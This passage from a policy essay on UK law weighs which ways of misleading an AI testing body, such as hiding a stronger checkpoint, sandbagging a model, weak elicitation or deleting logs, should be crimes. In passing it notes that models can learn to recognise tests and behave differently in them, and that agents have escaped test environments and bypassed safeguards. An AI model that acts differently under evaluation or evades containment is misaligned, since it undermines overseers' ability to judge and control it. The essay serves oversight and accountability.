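Tests for the older products were also more settled. A prescribed test shows whether a car meets the nitrogen oxide limit, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement. A model's score depends so much on elicitation that a prosecutor would find it easier to prove that a developer hid a high score than that it made too little effort to obtain one.

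A court could draw the wrong conclusion about AI from the Volkswagen case, which looks like the closest parallel. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's software to recognise a test, so its existence was strong evidence that somebody intended to cheat. An AI model can learn to recognise a test and behave differently without anyone having designed it to do so. If a model behaved differently in testing and in ordinary use, that would therefore be a reason to investigate the developer, but much weaker evidence of a crime.

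## Should misleading the testing body be a crime, or is a fine enough?

A fine is probably enough for late replies, careless gaps and honest errors. The case for a criminal offence is stronger where someone knowingly or recklessly misleads the body about a model, or destroys evidence. That case rests mainly on the difficulty of setting a fine high enough to deter, since research gives only modest support to the idea that the threat of prison keeps executives honest. The main drawback of an offence is that developers' staff would speak less freely. There is little evidence that developers would keep models out of Britain because misleading testers was a crime.

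### The principles behind UK penalties

In 2006 Richard Macrory, a law professor, reviewed regulators' penalties for the government in *Regulatory Justice: Making Sanctions Effective*. He found that regulators relied too heavily on prosecution, which he thought should be kept for serious cases. He argued that a penalty should aim to change the offender's behaviour, remove any profit from the breach and deter future breaches. Ministers accepted his recommendations, and the Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 allowed them to give many regulators new powers to fine.

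Under the 2008 Act, a regulator must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that a company has committed an offence before fining it. A testing body with powers modelled on that Act would therefore lose the lower standard of proof, which is one of the main attractions of civil penalties. The Online Safety Act and the Competition Act are better models because they don't impose that condition.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a stricter test in its 2010 consultation paper *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts*. Its provisional view was that regulation should rely on criminal offences only for seriously reprehensible conduct, where a court could justifiably imprison a first offender or where only an unlimited fine would be adequate. The paper noted that Parliament and ministers had created more than 3,000 offences since 1997.

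An executive who knowingly supplies a weaker checkpoint, so that testers miss a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, would probably meet that test, but a manager who sends in a form two weeks late would not. The Commission also opposed new offences for conduct that the Fraud Act already covers, but that objection is weak here because a lie to AISI often falls outside the Act.

The Commission also proposes that the further conduct is from actual harm, the stronger the case for requiring proof of a mental element such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Misleading a tester doesn't directly injure anyone, so on this principle the offence should exclude honest mistakes.

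### When a fine becomes a price

Suppose a developer expects to make £50 million by giving a false answer that lets it release a model a month early, and thinks the testing body has a one in 20 chance of finding out. The expected cost of the lie is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so the fine would have to exceed £1 billion to make the lie unprofitable. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom could fine a company with a turnover of £10 billion at most £1 billion. If the chance of discovery were one in 50, the fine would have to exceed £2.5 billion.

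These figures are invented, but the chance of discovery may well be low, since testers see so little of what happens inside a developer. Lying also takes little effort, and one false sentence about a checkpoint can waste weeks of specialists' work and produce a result that is worse than none, because officials may rely on it. AISI cannot make up for this by checking everything itself. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, compared AISI's annual funding of £80 million with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion.

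A small fine can make behaviour worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late collections rose at those six centres and stayed high after the fine ended. The parents seem to have started seeing lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff. A fine of a few shekels is very different from a percentage of a company's turnover, so the study is mainly evidence against token fines.

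The best reply is that the testing body should get better at catching lies. If audits raised the chance of discovery to one in four, a fine of just over £200 million would be enough in the example above, and making the lie a crime would not itself uncover anything. That is a good argument for audits, but it doesn't deal with the employee who lies to meet a deadline or protect a bonus, because the company's shareholders pay the fine.

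A company can punish that employee, but usually the worst it can do is dismiss them. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in a 1993 paper on corporate liability that dismissal may be too weak a deterrent, which can justify public penalties for employees even when their employer also pays. Those penalties need not be criminal. The FCA, for example, can fine senior bankers and ban them from the industry. A British ban would be less of a deterrent to an engineer in San Francisco, who may never have planned to work in Britain.

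### What executives will sign

The best-known example of personal liability for corporate reports is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of each listed company to certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

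Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared companies' accounts before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). Until 2002, companies had increasingly used accounting estimates to raise their reported profits. They did this less after the Act, but did more to raise reported profits through real decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Companies probably reported more honestly, but their accounts did not necessarily give investors a truer picture of the business.

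The study can't isolate the effect of the threat of prison, because the Act also tightened auditing and the scandals themselves had frightened boards. But it suggests that if developers had to hand over bad internal test results and lying about them were a crime, they might decide it was safest not to run the tests. Large fines could have the same effect, so a testing law would need to require certain internal tests as well as honest reports of them.

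Broader research on corporate crime gives modest support to punishment. Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found in their review *What Works?* (2016) that the most consistent deterrent effect came where authorities combined several measures, such as inspections, education and penalties. Harsh penalties on their own had no reliable effect. Few studies in this field concern executives who lied to a regulator, so the findings may not apply to model testing.

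Personal liability can still improve a report before anyone signs it. A chief executive who could go to prison over a safety report has a good reason to ask who checked the figures. Many companies responded to Sarbanes-Oxley by making junior managers certify their own parts of the accounts. In an AI company, that practice could bring an engineer's doubts about a test to someone who would otherwise never hear them.

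A duty to be truthful could also help employees who want to report a lie. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers as its tenth gap. The Employment Rights Act 1996 already protects British workers who disclose a crime or a breach of a legal obligation, subject to conditions. Either a criminal offence or a duty backed only by fines would therefore extend that protection to workers who disclose lies told to the testing body.

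### Proof, lawyers and candour

The most obvious objection to a criminal offence is that prosecutors would struggle to prove it, which is partly why regulators prefer fines. If nobody is ever convicted, the offence may also make the law look weaker than it is.

Parliament can reduce this problem by adding a civil penalty for the same conduct, as it did in the Competition Act. The testing body could then fine a company for a wrong answer and ask for a prosecution only when it had good evidence of a lie. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is an appropriate safeguard when a person could go to prison. The difficulty of meeting that standard is a reason to add fines to the offence rather than replace it with them.

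Defensive lawyering is a more serious worry. Testers benefit when an engineer says a result looks odd, or suggests a prompt that worked better in-house. If a wrong remark could lead to a police interview, company lawyers would tell engineers to say nothing and send the testers cautious written answers a week later. The testing body might have more accurate documents but a worse understanding of the model.

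The threat of prosecution could also discourage companies from correcting mistakes. TikTok and Fenix both told Ofcom that they had given it wrong figures. A company that feared a criminal investigation might have taken longer to decide whether to tell the regulator, particularly if its early emails made the error look reckless.

Aviation law deals with a similar problem by separating mistakes from misconduct. Pilots and engineers in the UK must report many kinds of safety incident, and the rules generally protect them from punishment for honest errors they disclose, but not for wilful misconduct. An AI testing law could copy this approach by promising not to prosecute anyone who promptly corrected an unintentional error. It could also apply the offence only to formal written answers, which would leave engineers free to talk but let some spoken lies go unpunished.

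### Whether developers would walk away

AISI's access depends on goodwill, and a developer might prefer not to help if its staff could be convicted for what they said. This objection is strongest against making it an offence to lie in a voluntary test, because the developer could avoid the risk by refusing the test. It is weaker if Parliament also makes testing compulsory, though the testers would still want informal help that a notice cannot compel.

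Goodwill has not secured reliable access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Britain had no offence of lying to testers that could have discouraged the company from cooperating. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had called for a regulator with power to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

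American practice is a better test of the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with AISI's American counterpart in August 2024. Because that body is part of a federal department, knowingly lying to it about a model could already be a crime under the general American law on false statements, with a maximum sentence of five years. This suggests that criminal liability for lying need not end voluntary testing, though the companies had stronger reasons to please their own government than they have to please Britain's.

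Ministers' main fear is that Britain would lose access to the models if it legislated. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing for that reason, according to Business Quarter. The previous day Metreweli had called for developers to give independent researchers access before release, comparing this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. The government would rather pursue common standards through its G20 presidency in 2027. Any agreement would probably still need national laws to enforce it.

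Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, made a similar case against the AI agent clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith argued that Britain has no general-purpose model developer and needs quick access to the best foreign models to find weaknesses in its software before attackers do. Smith also pointed out that a foreign developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

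The best evidence on this fear is the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (June 2026), which lists 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release in the UK and EU with release in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

Researchers found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK, or about 26 models, and 11% in the EU. Meta had the highest rates, at about 15% in the UK and 26% in the EU. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across both places to regulation. Most of the rest had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

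Smith cites the 7% figure as evidence that regulation already delays British access, and the study broadly supports that. But the main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Those rules can require a company to change how it builds a product, whereas a ban on lying to testers only requires an honest company to check its answers.

The delays have also become rarer. The researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in the UK or EU in the first five months of 2026. The UK never waited for a model that ranked highest on a standard index of capability, while the EU waited 71 days for the web version of one, Claude 3 Opus. By then, lying to the UK's data protection regulator had been a crime for years, and offences relating to Ofcom had carried prison sentences since January 2024. Such offences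 have not visibly kept models out of the UK, though this does not show that they are harmless.

The study offers less evidence on compulsory testing, because no UK law required it during the period. Three weeks of testing could plausibly delay a release by three weeks, whatever the penalty for lying. According to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers also warned that enforcement of the EU's AI Act could create barriers later. Reynolds's argument therefore has some force against a power to hold up releases, but much less against an offence of giving false answers.

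### What California, New York and the EU chose

California came closest to criminal penalties for false statements by AI developers. Senate Bill 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024, would have required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. Perjury covers only knowing falsehoods, so opponents exaggerated when they warned that developers could go to prison for misjudging what their models might do. Wiener still removed the perjury wording in August 2024, leaving only civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month for other reasons.

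Its successor, Senate Bill 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also bars the largest developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

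New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It too has civil penalties for false statements, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is about an hour's revenue. One objection to fines of that size is that a company can treat them as a business cost, though the publicity may hurt it more than the payment.

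The EU's AI Act is tougher. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide information and give it access to the model for evaluation. If the developer intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power began on 2 August 2026. A separate provision, mainly for other AI systems, sets a lower maximum fine of 1% or €7.5 million for misleading national authorities.

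None of these laws makes it a crime to mislead the authorities, but that is weak evidence that lawmakers think fines are enough. The EU cannot create criminal offences directly in a regulation like the AI Act, and leaves most criminal law to its member states. In the United States, lying to federal officials is already a federal crime. Britain can create such an offence, and has no general one that protects AISI. The Californian episode is more useful as a political warning. Ministers who proposed an offence would have to explain early and clearly that it would not cover wrong predictions about a model.

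### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which addresses part of the same problem by agreement. In October 2026 Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

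Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a published conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help rival developers. Readers could learn that the evidence existed but could not judge it.

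The access was still valuable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report from August put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version that METR read was less certain and described a speed-up greater than two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A prosecutor could hardly call the public statement false, since the company's central estimate was just under two, but METR could tell readers that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Inside access can expose this kind of slanted wording, which a criminal offence would rarely cover.

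OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms on redaction, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a six-week project. The table compares these terms with those of METR's November report on Anthropic.

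| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended heavily on what it removed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable; what staff said, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something |
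| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models used only inside the company | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Critics told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that these terms fell short of the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Assessors can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others, and that it expected the arrangements to deepen. In December Apollo said OpenAI had limited its access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, warned that the limits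 could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Agreements like these last only as long as the company wants them to. In an earlier METR exercise with several developers, any company could withdraw partway through for any reason, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Evaluators inside a company still depend on honest answers. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written replies to questions and interviews with staff. Having the documents might make a false reply easier to spot, but the company would not have broken British law by giving one.

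Parliament could build on these arrangements. Transluce's complete findings will already go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and an Act could require developers to send the unredacted version to the testing body as well. Trade secrets could still be redacted from the version that rivals see. OpenAI also provides Apollo with formal written confirmations, and the Act could make it an offence to give evaluators a confirmation of this kind that the signatory knew to be false. The criminal risk would then attach to a short document that lawyers would check anyway, and engineers could keep talking to evaluators without fear of prosecution for a mistaken remark.

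## Which conduct in model testing should be an offence?

Conduct should be an offence mainly when the testing body may not be able to tell that something is wrong. Testers can easily see refusal and delay, but they may never discover a lie about a checkpoint. Lying to testers, tampering with a test and destroying evidence should therefore be crimes when done knowingly, and in some cases recklessly. Refusal and delay should usually lead to a civil penalty.

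Harm alone doesn't justify an offence. Engineers must also be able to tell what the law requires of them, and prosecutors must be able to prove that someone broke it. Some of the most harmful conduct is hard to prohibit clearly, hard to prove, or both.

### Withholding a stronger checkpoint

Leading developers usually have stronger models than the ones they sell. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones. Having a stronger model is therefore no sign of wrongdoing, but it matters a great deal which model the testers see.

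AISI measures how long a cyber task a frontier model can reliably finish. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that this length had been doubling every five months since late 2024. Most of the latest models were well ahead of that trend. At that doubling rate, a checkpoint five months behind the developer's best would manage tasks only half as long.

A general duty to hand over anything stronger would be unworkable. A training run can leave hundreds of checkpoints, most of them untested, and one may be best at hacking while another is best at biology. A notice can instead require the checkpoint with the highest score that the developer had recorded on a named test by a given date. Investigators could then prove a breach from the developer's own score tables, if they could obtain them.

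It should be a crime for a developer to hide the stronger checkpoint after such a notice. The closest precedent is the false-information offence in section 44 of the Competition Act. A developer that admits to having a stronger checkpoint but refuses to share it should face a civil penalty. If nobody has asked, silence should be punishable only if the AI testing Act lists stronger checkpoints among the things developers must disclose.

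Developers would object that an unreleased model is one of their most valuable secrets and that every outside connection gives thieves another way in. That may be a good reason to refuse, or to insist on tighter security for the test, but it doesn't justify telling the testers that the model does not exist.

### Supplying a different model from the one people will use

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and it came second. The version that anyone could download ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it later. Meta's launch material had described the leaderboard entry as an experimental chat version, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

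This was not a safety test, and Meta's disclosure, however inconspicuous, would have made it hard to prove that the company made a false statement. But the episode shows how much two models with the same name can differ. In a safety test, a developer would instead be tempted to send a version with weaker abilities or stronger safeguards than the one people will use.

The law can avoid relying on model names by requiring the developer to identify the model's checkpoint file. Software can compute a short fingerprint from the file, which changes if any part of the file changes. The developer would normally compute the fingerprint, because the testers seldom hold the file, so this requirement would not stop a determined liar. But it would create a written claim that an investigator could check later.

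The tested and released models cannot always be identical, partly because a developer may change a model after testers find a weakness in it. The developer's duty should therefore be to state which checkpoint the testers have, which one it plans to release, and what has changed between the two. The duty should also cover models that only the developer's staff use. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists insufficient controls on this internal use as its fourth gap.

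Knowingly or recklessly making a false statement about a model's identity should be a crime. Failing to report an important later change should lead to a civil penalty, but trivial changes should not count. Dating each statement would largely meet the objection that an honest one could soon be wrong because some companies' products switch between several models and change every week. A company that made an innocent mistake would face a penalty only if it had no reasonable excuse.

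### Preparing a model to score low

A developer can deliberately lower a model's score on a test. This may be the most harmful conduct, because the testers could have the right file, full access and complete records and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Deliberately making a model underperform in tests is among the hardest offences to define and prove. Ordinary safety training can also lower a model's scores, because it makes the model less willing to carry out dangerous tasks, so the law should forbid only changes made to mislead the testers. A suspicious pattern of results would be weak evidence of that purpose, since models can learn by themselves to recognise tests and behave differently in them. A prosecutor would probably need internal messages or a witness from inside the company.

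The closest precedents are *R v Vreones*, which concerned tampered wheat samples, and the offence of marketing a car with a defeat device. Under the three older regulatory Acts, a prosecutor would mostly have to rely on intentional obstruction.

A separate offence of altering a model to mislead testers would be useful, even though prosecutors could rarely prove it. The developer will usually also have told the testers that the model was its normal one, and that lie would be easier to charge. But a separate offence would cover an engineer who altered the model and made no statement to anyone. It would also make clear to colleagues that they had a crime to report. The offence should require an intention to mislead, and a developer should face no civil penalty if its model behaves oddly in a test for reasons the developer did not intend.

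### Misreporting abilities, incidents and effort

A duty to report test scores accurately is easier to state than a duty to report incidents, because a score is a number. Narayan told Parliament that in several cases over the summer of 2026, AI agents left to work for hours or days had taken consequential actions that their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each reported such incidents. The companies had no general legal duty to tell AISI, and the Committee lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting as its sixth gap.

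An Act would have to define "incident" before it could punish anyone for leaving one out. The Committee's examples would be a good start: agents breaking out of test environments, getting into government systems and bypassing safeguards. Without a definition, a developer could leave out a serious case because someone had labelled it a software bug.

It should be a crime to knowingly or recklessly give the testing body a false account of an incident or a test score. Reporting an incident late should lead to a civil penalty. Honest predictions should carry no sanction, even if they turn out to be wrong. For example, a scientist who says that a model could not help a novice make a biological weapon has lied only if they did not believe it.

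Weak elicitation is more difficult, because a developer can honestly obtain several different scores for the same model. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt. If the developer allows one attempt, the expected score is 15%. If it allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is about 80%. A developer could report only the lower figure and let the testers assume it is the model's limit.

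The law cannot sensibly require developers to get the highest possible score from a model, since another week of work might always raise it. Poor effort should therefore carry no sanction by itself. But a developer can report how many attempts it allowed, which tools the model had and how long its staff worked on the test, and a civil penalty would be suitable if it left these details out. It should be a crime for a developer to report 15% as the model's maximum score when its own staff have recorded 80%.

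This approach leaves a loophole, because a developer that barely tries to get a high score from its model will have no higher score to hide. The testing body could narrow it by setting a minimum number of attempts and a list of tools in its notice. A developer that fell short would then be in breach, and nobody would have to judge whether its effort was good enough.

### Deleting logs and silencing staff

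Deleting a log, unlike refusing a request, may be irreversible. The duty to keep logs is clear once the testing body has sent a notice listing them. Proving a breach is harder, because a company's systems often record who deleted a file and when, but may not show what was in it. The offence should therefore depend on whether the notice covered the log or the person expected the testers to ask for it, so that the prosecution need not prove that its contents were damaging.

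Deleting logs to keep them from the testers should be a crime, as it already is for material subject to an Ofcom notice. Carelessly leaving automatic deletion running after a notice should lead to a civil penalty, although some reckless destruction is a crime under the Competition Act. Routine deletion before anyone expects a test should carry no penalty. A notice should set an end date for the duty to keep logs, because logs can contain users' private conversations and data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

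Staff can tell testers things that are not in any log. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs in October 2026 that they had left over safety concerns, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Testers would benefit from hearing such concerns before people resign, but companies can use money to discourage staff from speaking. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

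The closest existing offence is section 33(1)(f) of the Health and Safety at Work Act, which covers preventing another person from answering an inspector. Its wording includes no mental element, so an offence copied from it might cover a manager who simply sent a better-informed colleague to a meeting. Companies have good reasons to choose who speaks for them, such as protecting customers' secrets.

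A better offence would cover threatening, punishing or paying someone to keep them from answering the testing body's questions. Such pressure often leaves evidence in contracts or messages. A civil penalty is enough if a company fails to make available an engineer named in a notice. Sending a lawyer with the engineer should be lawful, even if it makes the conversation less useful.

Employment law partly deals with this by making void any contract term that stops a British worker from making a protected disclosure. But that rule does not punish the manager who demanded the term, and an engineer may not know that the term is unenforceable.

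### Delaying or restricting access

Delay is easy to prove and can do serious harm, but it is usually a poor subject for a criminal offence. The testers know when the developer connects them three weeks late or limits them to 100 requests a day. Such a limit can spoil a test almost as badly as a late connection. A test with ten attempts at each of 200 tasks needs at least 2,000 requests, which would take 20 days at that rate. Many tasks need far more than one request per attempt.

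A notice can set a start date and a minimum number of requests, and a developer that breaches it should face a civil penalty. The testing body should also be able to postpone the model's release for as long as the developer delayed the test, so that the developer gains nothing by waiting. If refusing access had been a criminal offence in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic staff could have been prosecuted for following their own government's request.

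Making delay a crime on the same terms as the Online Safety Act's offence of ignoring an information notice would add little beyond a conviction, because that offence carries only a fine. Some would still want delay to be an offence because a wealthy developer can afford civil penalties, but it could afford a fine too. Prison would be more suitable for someone who cut off a running test to prevent a bad result. An employee who blamed a technical fault that never happened should be charged with giving false information.

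### The conduct sorted

| Conduct | Closest existing offence | Crime | Civil penalty | No sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a stronger checkpoint | Competition Act, s.44 | Hiding it after a notice has asked for it | Refusing openly | Silence when neither a notice nor the Act requires disclosure |
| Supplying a different model | Competition Act, s.44 | Knowing or reckless lie about which model it is | Failing to report an important later change | Trivial changes |
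| Misreporting abilities or incidents | Competition Act, s.44 | Knowing or reckless false account | Late or missing report | Honest prediction that proves wrong |
| Presenting weak elicitation as the maximum | Financial services Act, s.177(4) | Calling a score the maximum while knowing of a higher one | Leaving out the method, or falling short of the notice | Poor effort alone |
| Preparing a model to score low | Health and safety Act, s.33(1)(h) | Altering the model or test in order to mislead | None | Ordinary safety training; unexplained behaviour |
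| Deleting logs | Online Safety Act, s.109(5) | Intending to keep them from the testers | Careless deletion after a notice | Routine deletion before a test is likely |
| Stopping staff from speaking | Health and safety Act, s.33(1)(f) | Threats, punishment or payment for silence | Failing to make a named person available | Choosing a spokesperson; sending a lawyer |
| Delaying or restricting access | Online Safety Act, s.109(1) | Cutting off a test to prevent a result | Late or limited access | Delay with a reasonable excuse |

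### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The most detailed British draft on these questions appears to be ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill's main purpose is to ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by overcoming the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Its powers to inspect and test models are meant to enforce that ban.

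The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter supporting it, but the government said it was not the right approach. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that Bills of this kind very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers left open the possibility of narrower measures on national security risks. The Bill's testing clauses are the part they could most easily reuse.

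MPs can introduce such a Bill before publishing its full text, so the version before the Commons may differ from ControlAI's draft. The clause numbers and wording below come from the draft.

Clause 25 would give inspectors much of what AISI needs. They could require access to any AI system, operate and test it themselves, and demand the technical help they need to do so effectively. They could also forbid the developer to keep the test's contents, or to observe or record the test more than is necessary to give that help. That would make it harder to prepare a model for the same questions next time. Ministers could usefully copy these provisions into any regulations they make under the AI agent clause.

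The conditions for an inspection are less satisfactory. Inspectors could inspect a company only if they reasonably suspected certain offences, or if the company had duties under clause 12 or "monitoring obligations" under clause 13. Clause 12 mainly concerns companies that supply computing power. Clause 13 requires precautions in training but does not mention monitoring, so a developer could argue that it has no monitoring obligations until regulations create them. If that argument succeeded, inspectors could not routinely test a developer they did not suspect of an offence.

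Clause 19 contains the offence of concealing information. A person commits it by giving false or misleading information "under section 12 or section 13" with the intention of concealing information relevant to functions under the Act. The offence also covers destroying, altering or concealing information that those sections require. The maximum sentence is two years.

On that wording, clause 19 does not cover a false answer to an inspector, because inspectors ask their questions under clause 25. A cloud company would commit the offence if it lied in its regular return about who was using its chips. A model developer that lied to an inspector about its strongest checkpoint would commit it only if regulations under clause 13 had also required the developer to report that information.

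This looks like an oversight, but a prosecutor might still be able to charge someone who lies to an inspector. Clause 25 makes it an offence to obstruct an inspector intentionally or to fail to comply with an inspector's requirement, in either case without reasonable excuse. Clause 30 repeats both offences and sets a maximum of two years in prison. A deliberate lie would probably count as obstruction. In *Rice v Connolly*, where a man refused to give police his details, the court distinguished silence from deliberately telling a false story, which no citizen has a right to do. Section 5 of the Perjury Act might also apply, because it covers spoken answers that an Act requires, and clause 25 lets inspectors require explanations.

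The defence would argue that clause 19 of the Bill covers false information only in relation to two other clauses, so Parliament must have meant to leave inspections out. A court might reject this, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding a reference to clause 25.

Even then, reckless answers would be hard to prosecute. An executive who signed an answer without caring whether it was true would probably lack the intent to conceal that clause 19 requires, and any intent to obstruct. The prosecution would have to argue that an inaccurate answer fails to comply with a requirement to give information. The Online Safety Act settles this point by requiring companies to ensure that their answers are accurate, but ControlAI's draft has no such duty.

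In other respects clause 30 goes too far. It makes any failure to meet an inspector's requirement a crime unless the person has a reasonable excuse, so a developer's manager who sent a file two days late could in theory go to prison. Yet a cloud company that ignored its duties under clause 12 would face only a civil penalty. There seems to be little reason to treat the developer's delay as so much more serious.

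The draft does better at preserving logs and protecting staff. Clause 27 allows the Home Secretary to order a person to preserve data, and breaching the order is an offence under clause 30. Clause 24 calls for regulations that would protect whistleblowers and make retaliation against them a crime. Clause 23 sensibly requires a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution does not stop people from reporting accidents.

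### The 48% and 71% checkpoints

Suppose a testing body sends a developer a notice demanding access to its most capable checkpoint for a test of hacking ability. The developer has two candidates, one that solves 48% of the tasks on its own cyber test and one that solves 71%. An executive who knows both scores hopes for a milder report, so he sends the weaker one with a letter saying it is the most capable.

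Under wording modelled on the Health and Safety at Work Act, sending the 48% checkpoint would breach the requirement, and the prosecution would not have to prove a mental element. The false letter is less clearly an offence. Section 33(1)(k) covers statements that purport to comply with a requirement to give information, but this notice required only access, so the executive could argue that the letter was voluntary.

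The Competition Act wording would cover the letter more easily, because section 44 applies to false information connected with the regulator's functions, whether or not anyone demanded it. Failing to supply the 71% checkpoint would itself lead only to a civil penalty. The financial services wording would also cover the letter, because section 177(4) applies to false information that a person gives while purporting to comply with any requirement under the relevant part of the Act. Clause 19 would not cover the letter.

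If the executive sent the 48% checkpoint without a letter, the prosecution would have to argue that supplying it in response to the notice implied that it was the right one. Under the competition and financial services wording, a court would also have to accept that supplying a model for testing counts as providing information. It might well accept this, but the point is uncertain.

Hiding the 71% checkpoint could also fall under the suppression offences, because in both of those Acts a "document" includes information recorded in any form, which arguably includes a checkpoint. That argument is weaker if the notice asked only for remote access, because the developer never had to produce the file. The financial services offence would also require an actual or likely investigation.

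The results differ again if the developer sends the 48% checkpoint by mistake, because nobody has told the responsible manager about the other score.

| Wording | With a false letter | With no letter | By honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety Act | Crime: breach of the requirement | The same | Still a crime on the wording |
| Competition Act | Crime: false information | Civil penalty; crime if the court accepts an implied statement | Civil penalty, unless reasonable excuse |
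| Financial services Act | Crime: false information | Possible contempt; crime if the court accepts an implied statement | Possible contempt, unless reasonable excuse |
| ControlAI draft, clause 19 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| ControlAI draft, clauses 25 and 30 | Crime: obstruction or non-compliance | Probably the same | Crime, unless reasonable excuse |

Under all of these laws, the developer could also argue that "most capable" is vague and that the 71% checkpoint may be worse at everything except hacking. Its higher score may also come from better tools, more attempts or luck. Chance alone would very rarely produce a 23-point gap between two equally able models on a test of 100 independent tasks, but it could well do so on a test of only about 20. A notice would avoid much of this dispute if it specified the checkpoint with the highest recorded score on a named test.

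### A model clause

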